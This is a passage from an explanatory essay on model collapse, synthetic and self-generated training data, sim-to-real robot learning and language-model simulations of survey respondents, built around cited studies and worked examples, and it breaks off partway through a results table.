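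Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in the language experiment. Accumulation stabilised the models because these original stories stayed in the training set, even though no person had written them. This weakens the argument that model collapse proves AI needs people.

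### Does a bounded error count as collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse, partly because they define "collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of a model that generated faces doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

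*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) adds a stricter test, which counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of real data. By this test, even the linear models that accumulated data had collapsed. Ten rounds of real data would have cut their error to about a tenth of c, but ten rounds of mostly synthetic data left it above c. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating data produces a worse final model than using only real data would.

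Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation experiments, think a catastrophic decline is unlikely because people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. They also point out that collapse can take a very long time. In the bedtime example, with a million residents instead of 100, the expected loss of variance would be one part in a million per round. But Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare cases, and they warn that this may harm minorities most.

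A more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied regression on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones that follow a slightly wrong rule. Even if only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic, they found, larger datasets eventually stop helping. With enough data, the extra error in their simplest case approaches

p² × D,

where p is the synthetic share and D measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. At p = 0.01, the extra error is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the data were synthetic. So a small share does set a floor under the error, but the floor may be too low to matter.

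Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They fit a normal distribution to a growing pool of real and generated samples without distinguishing between the two. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. For example, a share of 1/ln t in round t is sufficient, but 1/√t is not.

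The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the generator. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic rule stays wrong by a fixed amount, as it would if one flawed model had written all the synthetic text. Turgeman and Tirer refit their generator every round, so it becomes more accurate as real data arrive.

Their guarantee can require too much data to be useful in practice, though. When generated samples make up less than half of each new batch, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. When they make up 90 per cent, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

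More complex models have sources of error that are absent when fitting a normal distribution. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by gradually removing noise, and they rely on several approximations. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one of these, truncation, is enough by itself to make the models drift away from the real data. When Turgeman and Tirer trained a diffusion model on small pictures, later rounds gave better results than the first with every fixed share of fresh real data. But when generated pictures heavily outnumbered real ones, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theory doesn't predict.

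Training on generated data can also produce orderly data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a mathematical study of how languages pass from one generation to the next, predicts that successive learners can arrive at a stable, well-structured dataset. But a stable language may not resemble the one the first learner heard, so this doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how people speak now.

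### Rewriting the same text

Developers of large language models rarely train on text that a model generated without guidance. More often, they have one model rewrite existing documents, then train the next model on a mix of the originals and the rewrites. This seems to help, at least for one or two rounds.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At larger data budgets, training on a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than training on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Training only on textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from keywords gave notably worse results than ordinary pages, and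 a mixture with two-thirds such chapters was also worse.

The comparison suggests that the amount of content the generator has to supply matters. A rephrased page keeps most of the original author's facts, but a chapter written from keywords depends on what the generator learned in training. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of generation, so their results provide little evidence about slow decay over many rounds.

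Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, set a harder test by limiting themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text, mostly from before language models were common. A model trained on this text rewrote it as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They then trained a new model of the same size on the originals and rewrites together. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the originals alone.

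The rewriter had seen only the same 5 billion tokens, so it couldn't add facts about the world, and the gain came from computation. Rereading the originals stopped helping after about three passes, but the learner still benefited from new versions of them. Chess records that put the final position first help in a similar way.

A student model can also outperform its teacher on some kinds of text. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture containing 32 per cent rewrites, using about a tenth of the computing used to train the rewriter. The new model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of web text, but was slightly worse on average.

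*It's All Training* (2026) drops natural text from the training set altogether. The company Pleias and its academic partners generated nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. When they prompted one large model with changing instructions, it produced questions with a narrow range of phrasings. To get more variety, they randomly chose each question's type, difficulty and style, and the kind of user asking it.

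The project's 600-million-parameter model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents. It lagged behind other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, presumably because the encyclopedia articles covered less ground. People wrote those articles, and the pipeline also learned from a leading language model trained on far more human text. So the project shows that a modest amount of human writing can be made more useful for training, but it doesn't show that a language model can do without any.

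### Self-play and its verifiers

Rewriting helps a model learn more from the data it already has. To improve on its examples, the model needs a verifier to identify better answers.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If it trains on all its answers, nine-tenths of its examples are wrong. If a verifier passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, half of the answers that remain are right. Training on those should improve the model, and its next batch of answers will be better still. But a verifier can't help with a problem the model never solves, because the model produces no right answers to keep.

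AlphaZero had a perfect verifier. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that it was given the rules of the game but no human games, and began by playing random moves. At each turn it searched through continuations, guided by a neural network, and the network then learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. In chess it passed Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training. After 44 million games against itself, by which point its progress had slowed sharply, it played Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

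AlphaZero didn't have to preserve variety to succeed. If one opening always won, a player that used only that opening could be an ideal chess champion, but it would be useless as a model of human players, who use many openings.

Language models need a different verifier, and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) used a Python interpreter. One model invented small programming puzzles and then solved them. Solving one meant working out a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program to match some examples. The interpreter checked whether each puzzle worked and whether the answer was right. The model earned the highest reward for inventing puzzles it could solve only occasionally.

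A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained through self-play, without any human-written puzzles, gained about ten points on average across programming and mathematics tests. Larger models gained more, while a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off early. All of them had learned from human text and code before self-play began.

*R-Zero*, which Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, used no outside verifier. One copy of a model wrote questions, and another answered each one several times. The system treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the first copy for questions that the second got right about half the time. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning.

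But the system made its own verifier less reliable. As the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. Majority voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong one 40 per cent of the time, the vote will select the wrong one. Training on that answer will make the right one even rarer, so correct but rare answers disappear here because the verifier filters them out, rather than by chance.

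Models that try to correct their own work have the same problem. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that such self-refinement routinely stops producing improvements within a few iterations, and that a model's faulty reflection can reinforce its mistaken beliefs.

### Giving self-play something to read

Liu and colleagues made the case for outside documents in *SPICE*, also from 2025, arguing that self-play between two copies of a model has two weaknesses. Errors in the questions and answers build up because nothing outside the model corrects them. Both copies also know the same things, so the one asking questions can't really challenge the one answering, and the questions become repetitive.

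As a remedy, they showed the questioner a document from a large collection and hid it from the answerer. The questioner wrote a question whose answer was in the document, and the system checked the reply against that answer. Liu and colleagues reported average gains of 8.9 per cent on mathematics and 9.8 per cent on general reasoning, larger than those from self-play without documents. They also found that the questions kept getting harder during training, though the published runs don't show how long this could last.

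Any errors in the documents pass to the questioner, because checking an answer against a document doesn't show whether the document is right. The results support using outside information, but it needn't come from people.

A little human guidance can improve self-training, though. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (late 2025), Yu and colleagues added a small set of human-labelled examples to a system like *R-Zero*. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored three points higher on mathematics than it had with *R-Zero*, and matched a model trained on 20 times as much human data. Yu and colleagues observed that self-play without such guidance often levels off quickly or gets worse.

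### Can a closed system keep producing anything new?

A system can avoid decay and still run out of new things to produce. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) formalises this concern using a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as games, programs or designs, and an observer who tries to predict each artefact from the earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artefacts are both novel and learnable.

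Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The artefacts are novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

They are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

So an observer who stops watching makes larger errors the further ahead they predict, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting. Tosses of a fair coin fail both conditions, because the error neither grows nor falls. The simulated town fails the novelty condition, because its bedtimes become easier to predict as they bunch around 11 p.m.

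Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended within Go because its moves surprised expert players, who then learned from them. AlphaZero seems to qualify too, even though it saw no human games. Hughes and colleagues don't count a language model trained on a fixed dataset, because an observer who studied enough of its output would run out of things to learn.

No closed system has met the definition indefinitely. Chess and Go each have a best possible way to play, so a program can't keep finding better moves forever. More generally, any deterministic computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If nothing enters from outside, it must eventually repeat itself, and an observer who has recorded the whole cycle can predict everything that follows.

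This limit matters little in practice, because a thousand bits allow more than 10³⁰⁰ states, too many for anyone to observe. In a narrow field, a closed system can probably remain open-ended to a human observer for a lifetime. Nobody has shown that one can do so across science or culture as a whole, and the language-model experiments give little reason to expect it yet, because they tended to level off without outside input.

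### Does the outside input have to be human?

For many purposes, a model can learn from its own output without fresh data from people. The rules of chess kept AlphaZero from degrading, a Python interpreter did the same for *Absolute Zero*, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues stabilised their language models with stories that other models had written. A model that predicts tomorrow's temperature can get fresh data from a thermometer.

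Human writing still matters a great deal in practice. All of these language-model experiments used either human-written text or models that had learned from it. Human writing may become more valuable as generated text spreads. Turgeman and Tirer considered a pool of a million samples, 90 to 95 per cent of them generated, and calculated that identifying the real samples and using only those would improve the estimate as much as a thousandfold increase in real data. An archive of human writing would provide this advantage until it went out of date.

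Suppose the town's largest factory moves its morning shift, and the average bedtime changes from 11 p.m. to midnight. A simulation that keeps all its old data will still put the average at 11 p.m., even if it preserves a realistic spread of bedtimes. If 10 per cent of each round's bedtimes come from current residents and the researcher no longer resets the average, the simulated average moves a tenth of the remaining way to midnight each round and covers half the gap in about seven rounds. The new bedtimes could come from a survey or from records of when the lights go out, both of which require real residents.

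## What does a physical environment supply that a simulated one leaves out?

A simulated environment contains what its makers put into it and whatever follows from that. In a physical environment, things that nobody thought of can also affect what happens. The argument that humans are irreplaceable relies on this difference, since one of its premises is that much of human variety comes from having a body in a physical world. Robots provide a good test of the difference because we can see whether a robot that learned in simulation can pick up a real cup. Engineers call the loss of performance between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

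### The rocket that nobody has launched

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation depends on gathering real data first. The essay, from his newsletter Understanding AI, is undated but probably appeared around the turn of 2024. It responds to a reader, Isaac King, who had suggested that physics, like chess, is a set of fairly simple rules. If so, an AI could simulate the physical world and train in that simulation, much as AlphaZero trained by playing itself.

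Lee imagines an AI that designs a rocket by launching simulated ones. A 500-tonne rocket contains more than 10³¹ atoms, so the simulator has to leave almost everything out. To decide what is safe to leave out, its programmer needs to know how rockets fail. Somebody may order a part that can't withstand the heat, fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or the pre-launch checklist may lack a step. A programmer who understood these failures well enough to simulate them could probably have avoided them in the real rocket. The simulator is likely to leave out any failure that nobody has foreseen.

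Lee's argument works better for the checklist than for the fuel. Sloshing follows from the known laws of fluid motion. A programmer might model the fuel as a liquid simply because it is one, then see the simulated rocket unexpectedly veer off course. She can also look for harmful simplifications by modelling one component in finer detail and checking whether the flight path changes. With enough computing power, she could do this for every component. But she cannot work out from the laws of physics which step a tired technician left off the checklist.

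Even a simulation of every atom would have to start from the actual rocket's condition, including any hairline crack in a weld. Lee makes this point about initial conditions using an AI that plans an invasion of Taiwan for China. The AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan or its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is on both sides, and whether the American public would support intervention, none of which it can deduce from first principles. China also can't stage practice invasions to find out how far its war games differ from reality, whereas the driverless-taxi company Waymo could check its simulator against tens of millions of miles of real driving.

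A commenter who appears to be King accepted most of this. He expected a superintelligence to run better simulations than human engineers do, but agreed that it would still need outside data. The remaining dispute is about how much better those simulations would be and how much an AI could achieve with them.

### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, thinks that one part of the problem gets worse as models improve. *Sporks of AGI* (2025) discusses surrogate data, such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings from handheld grippers, which developers use because recordings of real robots at work are expensive. The title compares this data to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either.

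Surrogate data helps a model learn behaviour that works in both the surrogate and real settings, as long as the model treats the two alike. If every simulated mug has an unnaturally crisp shadow, a weak model may miss this and grip real mugs just as it gripped the simulated ones. A stronger model can notice the difference and learn a grip that it uses only when shadows are crisp. So the better a model is at telling the surrogate from the real thing, the less of its surrogate training carries over to the real setting. Developers can hide the difference, perhaps by blurring all the shadows, but Levine calls this lobotomising the model, since a strong model's value lies in its ability to use fine detail. He recommends using surrogate data to supplement real data, not replace it.

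One reader objected that this is close to a tautology, because the best thing to train on is obviously the thing itself. Tennis players develop much of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents, so the useful question is how much of the real thing a robot needs. Eric Jang argues on his website that a small amount is now enough, because developers can train a model on a broad surrogate and add a little data from the real robot at the end. His examples of surrogates began with recordings of other robots and moved on to hand-held grippers and videos filmed from a person's point of view. All of these record real objects on real tables, so they replace the robot's body but not the physical world.

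In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Levine argued more generally that a system can use experience it creates for itself to rehearse and to consider what would happen if it acted differently, but learns nothing more about the world from it. This is an informal statement of the data processing inequality. Patel asked why pilots can learn in simulators when robots struggle to. Levine answered that a pilot knows she will have to fly a real aeroplane and uses the simulator with that in mind. A model trained on several kinds of data has no such aim, he said, and is more like somebody who masters a flying game and then finds himself in a cockpit.

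Levine expects models with a strong foundation of real data to make better use of simulation, as language models already do with synthetic text. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the useful overlap shrinks. A model that can tell simulation from reality might learn two unrelated skills, or it might, like the pilot, learn which parts of the simulation to trust. Nobody has settled which effect is larger. Another reader of *Sporks of AGI* proposed raising the share of synthetic data to see whether performance on the real task falls.

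### Training across many simulated worlds

Engineers can often cope with an inaccurate simulator by training in thousands of inaccurate ones that differ from each other. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe this technique, domain randomization. Visual randomization varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, while dynamics randomization varies physical properties such as mass and friction. Let ξ stand for one complete collection of settings and p(ξ) for the probabilities with which the developer draws them. The robot's policy π, the rule that chooses its actions, earns a score R(π, ξ) under those settings. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score,

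E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

If reality resembles one of the likelier draws, the policy should work there too.

Suppose a robot has to slide a mug half a metre across a table. A mug that starts at speed v travels

d = v²/(2μg)

before it stops, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures friction. If μ is always 0.3 in the simulator, the robot can learn to give the mug one shove at 1.7 metres per second. On a real table where μ is 0.2, the same shove sends the mug 75 centimetres, possibly onto the floor. If μ varies between 0.1 and 0.5 during training, no single shove works. The robot has to keep its hand on the mug, watch how far it has moved and adjust. That policy is slower, but it works on most tables, and the developer never had to measure any of them.

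Randomization can even compensate for causes the programmer left out. In one method that Liu and David describe, a second program learns to disturb the robot while the robot learns to keep working despite the disturbances. A rocket controller trained against sideways pushes might well cope with some sloshing even if its simulator contained no liquid. This weakens Lee's argument, because a programmer can prepare for an effect without knowing its cause. But fuel sloshes in response to the rocket's own steering, and badly timed corrections make the sloshing worse. A controller trained only on random pushes has no practice with pushes it causes itself.

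Measurement can replace some of the guesswork. Engineers record how real objects move and choose the settings that bring the simulator closest to the recording:

ξ̂ = the ξ that minimises Σₜ |sₜ − ŝₜ(ξ)|²,

where sₜ is the recorded position at time t and ŝₜ(ξ) is the simulated one. If a real mug leaves the robot's hand at 1 metre per second and slides 25 centimetres, μ comes to about 0.2. However, the mug would slide almost exactly as far if μ were 0.3 and the table sloped down by 10 centimetres per metre. No amount of computing on that one recording can separate the two explanations. Sliding the mug back the other way can, because it would travel only about 13 centimetres up the slope.

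A learned world model does without hand-written physics. Developers record what a robot's camera showed (o), what the robot did (a) and what the camera showed next, then train a network to estimate

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ).

The network can predict the consequences of a series of actions by feeding each prediction back in as input. It can learn effects that are hard to write down, such as how a towel crumples, if the recordings contain enough examples. But each prediction's error carries into the next, so a one-millimetre error per step, always in the same direction, puts a door handle five centimetres out of place after 50 steps.

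Levine told Patel that the most powerful source of synthetic experience is probably a very good learned model, which may capture fine detail better than any programmer could. But the model learns that detail from experience of the world, so observation is still needed earlier, to train the model.

### What robots have learned without real practice

The best recent results are much stronger than Lee's essay suggests. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a model, MolmoBot, trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no data from real robots. Researchers generated the demonstrations in a collection of more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes. They varied the lighting, textures, friction, joint damping and camera positions, and added noise to the robot's movements. MolmoBot then controlled a real arm in four settings at two institutions, and succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 attempts to pick up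 and place objects. π0.5, a model from Levine's own company trained on over 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2 per cent.

Part of that lead may come from MolmoBot's design. A model with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 46.5 per cent when trained on the simulated data. With 120 attempts each, that isn't clearly better than π0.5. The model did clearly beat the original π0, which learned from real robots, so for this task the simulated data was at least as useful as the real data.

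MolmoBot is also relevant to Levine's warning about hiding differences from a model. During training, the researchers froze the part of the model that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to quirks of the simulated images. This is a mild form of what Levine calls lobotomising, and it evidently did little harm. But that part had already learned from large collections of images and text, so MolmoBot had a lot of information about how the real world looks before it was trained in simulation.

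In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a simulator to a particular place. They photographed a real scene with a smartphone, using printed checkerboards to work out its scale. An AI agent built a virtual copy, set the masses and friction, and tested the result, for instance by opening a cabinet. Operators then steered a simulated humanoid robot through three long tasks, 15 times each, and software turned these 45 demonstrations into 4,800. If the simulated robot stopped slightly short of the cabinet, the software could move the cabinet to suit the robot, rerun the attempt and keep it if it succeeded.

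A real Unitree G1 robot trained only on this simulated data completed 66.7 per cent of its tasks, 20 percentage points more than when trained on real demonstrations in matching set-ups. Across five kinds of changed conditions, success rose from 23 to 69 per cent without further real demonstrations. However, generating the data was only 1.8 times as fast as collecting it in the real world. Yang and colleagues used no recordings of a real robot to train the policy, but they had to photograph the scene before they could simulate it.

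Other teams have done less well. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five models trained only in simulation on four tasks with a real arm. The best model had an average success rate of 25 per cent, ranging from 40 per cent for placing a banana on a plate to 10 per cent for hanging a mug on a rack. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a model that predicts future camera images as well as actions averaged 35 per cent after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. Both averages are based on only ten attempts per task.

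*High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) reports that, on a cube-stacking task, 200 simulated demonstrations were about as useful as 100 real ones. In its tests under changed conditions, combining simulated and real data worked best, which fits Levine's advice to use surrogates as a supplement.

Contact between surfaces is still hard to simulate because small deformations and microscopic roughness affect whether a grip holds. A version of MolmoBot specialised for doors grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures. Simulators already include most of what matters for moving household objects around, but it took trials with real robots to establish this.

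### Does a learner need a living body?

Some philosophers think a robot body wouldn't be enough even if its simulator were perfect. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no purely algorithmic system can have embodied agency, a living thing's ability to set and pursue its own goals. A cell's genes encode the enzymes it needs to read and copy those same genes, so its "software" and "hardware" continually produce each other. A robot's program doesn't produce its cameras or motors; engineers supply them and decide which signals the program receives.

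Jaeger concludes that algorithms operate in a "small world", where somebody has defined every variable and problem in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where they have to work out what is relevant from scarce and often misleading information. A bacterium must distinguish food from poison to survive, whereas nothing is at stake for a program that someone can erase and reload. Lee's rocket simulator is a small world because its programmer has already decided what can affect the rocket.

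A program in a robot can receive information from the large world even if it can't choose its own sensors. Levine told Patel about a laundry-folding robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts. When the extra shirt got in the way, the robot threw it back in the bin, although nobody had planned for this. Jaeger could point out that engineers had chosen the cameras, the grippers and the goal of folding laundry, but a robot doesn't need goals of its own to record that a shirt was in the way. Even if Jaeger is right about agency, an algorithm may still be able to get data from a body.

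Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that a moving body changes how data are obtained but not the kind of data. A robot can choose where to look and what to push, so it may work out causes and effects faster. But a program without a body could learn the same things from a large enough set of relevant observations. In the mug example, a robot can decide to slide the mug uphill, while a program that only reads recordings can observe this only if somebody has already recorded it.

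Beaulieu and Kriegman agree with Jaeger that today's robots lack something organisms have. In their view, real embodiment means taking part in building and maintaining one's own body, at the risk of destruction. A phone with a flat battery works again once someone recharges it, so running out of charge has no lasting consequences. They add that a program unable to move through space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot.

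The cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution. He directed energy to circuits whose output responded to sound, and over time they became sensitive to vibration, though he hadn't designed them to be. A simulation of those circuits could do the same only if its programmer had included the effect of vibration on the metal, whereas in the dish that effect was present whether or not anyone had thought of it. This is good evidence that physical systems offer a learner possibilities that a simulator's author may overlook. It doesn't show that the learner needs a human population, because Pask's circuits didn't need one.

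### What more computing can fix

More computing power can restore an omitted detail when engineers know the relevant law and the starting state but have too little of it to do the calculation. Examples include the sloshing of fuel and much of the bending of a rubber fingertip. An AI with vastly more computing power could simulate both in far greater detail and might discover failures that no engineer had foreseen. King's optimism is reasonable for problems like these.

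Computing can't supply the facts of a particular case, such as the friction of one floor or a crack in one weld. Sometimes a robot can manage without them. If U(a, ξ) is how well action a turns out when the facts are ξ, then learning the facts before acting is worth

E[maxₐ U(a, ξ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, ξ)].

Suppose a robot can make a delivery through the front door in two minutes if it is unlocked and ten if it is locked, or through the side entrance in four minutes. If half of front doors are locked, the robot should use the side entrance. Knowing about the lock in advance would save it one minute on average, cutting the time from four minutes to three. If the side entrance also took two minutes, knowing would save nothing. The robot can learn from simulated deliveries when to check a lock, but it can't learn from any number of them whether today's door is locked.

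Researchers also have to observe effects that no known law covers, because a simulator can calculate only the consequences of laws it has been given or has learned. A simulation can still help them choose which experiment to try first, as with the mug on the sloping table.

An AI could learn about mugs, doors or rockets without people, by taking measurements with its own cameras and robots. The invasion of Taiwan is harder to study this way. Satellites can count ships, but Lee's questions about morale and American public opinion are about what people think, so instruments can help answer them only by observing people.

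## How closely do simulated people match real people?

Surveying people is slow and expensive. A language model can simulate thousands of respondents at a fraction of the cost. How closely the simulated answers match those of real people depends on whether a researcher compares the average answer, the spread of answers, or each individual's answer.

Suppose four neighbours rate a new tram line out of ten and give it 2, 5, 5 and 8. A simulation in which all four answer 5 gets the average right but has no spread. One in which they answer 8, 5, 5 and 2 gets both the average and the spread right, but it swaps the answers of the neighbours who liked the line least and most. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Of these, 35 had checked only averages, 11 had checked the spread, and only 6 had compared simulated and real answers person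 by person across several questions.

### Building a simulated respondent

In a persona study, a researcher asks a language model to answer a survey question as a persona, such as a married 58-year-old in Ohio who left school at 18 and votes Republican. She repeats this with personas that together match the make-up of the population, then compares the answers with those from a real survey.

A digital twin uses far more data about one real person. Toubia and colleagues collected a widely used public dataset, Twin-2K-500, by asking over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences. Participants took an average of 145 minutes to answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin by putting all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then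 invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked their twins the new questions too. The studies had 1,784 human participants in total and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) started from two-hour interviews instead. An AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 Americans fixed questions about their lives and opinions and made up follow-ups as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

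In 2024, twins built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model each person's interview, survey answers or both, but withheld the answers it had to predict, and they dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

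### Averages

Language models are fairly good at predicting which questions will get high or low answers. Across 133 questions from the new Twin-2K-500 studies, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the twins' average answers and the human averages. The twins were less good at predicting the averages themselves. In Peng and colleagues' analysis, the twins' averages differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

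Some of these errors followed a pattern. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and less opposition to algorithms that screen job applicants. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where real participants made mistakes.

Even a modest bias greatly reduces what a large simulation is worth. Suppose half of a town's residents would say yes to a question, but simulated residents say yes 55 per cent of the time. A poll of n real residents has an expected squared error of 0.25/n. With k simulated residents, the expected squared error is about

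0.25/k + 0.05².

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second doesn't. An unlimited number of simulated residents is therefore as accurate as n real ones when 0.25/n = 0.05², which gives

n = 0.25/0.05² = 100.

A hundred simulated residents give an estimate about as accurate as 50 real ones would, and a million give one almost exactly as accurate as 100 real ones would. If the bias were two points, the limit would be 625 real residents, and if it were ten points, the limit would be 25. The pollster can't tell from the simulated answers how large the bias is.

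By the same calculation, Peng and colleagues' twins are equivalent to about 8 real people (1/0.352²), which they round to 10. In Park and colleagues' study, the average miss was 0.31 standard deviations for simulations based on demographics alone and 0.16 for those based on interviews and surveys, equivalent to about 10 and 39 real people. All of these figures are somewhat too high, because the calculation squares the average miss instead of averaging the squared misses, which would give large misses more weight.

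Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) developed a way to answer the question in their title, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, from data. They have a model generate answers to questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they use the first k simulated answers to compute an average and a margin of error, which they widen by a fixed factor. When k is small, the resulting range is so wide that it usually includes the human average. As k grows, the range narrows around the model's average, which may differ from the human one. In their illustration, the human average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6, and by about 18 answers the range no longer includes the human average. They choose the largest k at which the range still includes the human average on nearly all the questions, then divide it by the widening factor to get the number of people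 the model is worth.

Huang and colleagues explain the result by imagining that the model contains a fixed group of real people, one of whom answers each time. Even a million questions would only get answers from the same few people.

On 385 questions about American public opinion, GPT-4o was the best of eight models and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how often pupils would answer correctly, each was worth about 20 people or fewer. Perhaps models that can answer the questions correctly are bad at reproducing pupils' mistakes. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 100 in the example above, because here the margin has to work for nearly every question, not just a typical one. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones might do better.

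### Individual answers

A twin's answers can look accurate without reflecting anything specific to the person it represents. Peng and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the person's real answer, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Full twins averaged 0.748, but GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Giving the model hundreds of the person's answers in addition to 14 demographic facts raised the score by only 0.002, which wasn't statistically significant.

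The extra answers did help the twins capture differences between people. For each question, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers across participants. It averaged 0.20 for full twins, 0.15 for demographic personas and 0.08 with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20, roughly the same as that between height and intelligence, means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

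Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Centaur, a version of Llama that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned to predict human behaviour (*Nature*, 2025), did worse than GPT-4.1. This may be because Centaur uses an older base model or because of how Peng and colleagues formatted the questions.

Ahn and colleagues went on to ask whether people are simply too inconsistent to predict. They split each answer into four parts:

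answer = average for the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise.

People's answers differ from the average partly because of general tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything, and partly because of lasting reactions to particular questions, such as hating the new tram line but rating most things normally. The rest of the variation is noise. Ahn and colleagues could separate noise from lasting opinions because participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Lasting reactions to particular questions made up 55 per cent of the variation around the average, noise 39 per cent and general tendencies 6 per cent.

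People's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent of those reactions, but the twins captured only about 10 per cent, so people's inconsistency can't explain most of the twins' failure. Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a simple baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The baseline did better in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. It needs real answers to the question, which a researcher with a new question won't have. But it uses no information about the person, so a twin that does worse than the baseline shows little benefit from having that information.

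Park and colleagues' twins did much better. The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to the General Social Survey.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
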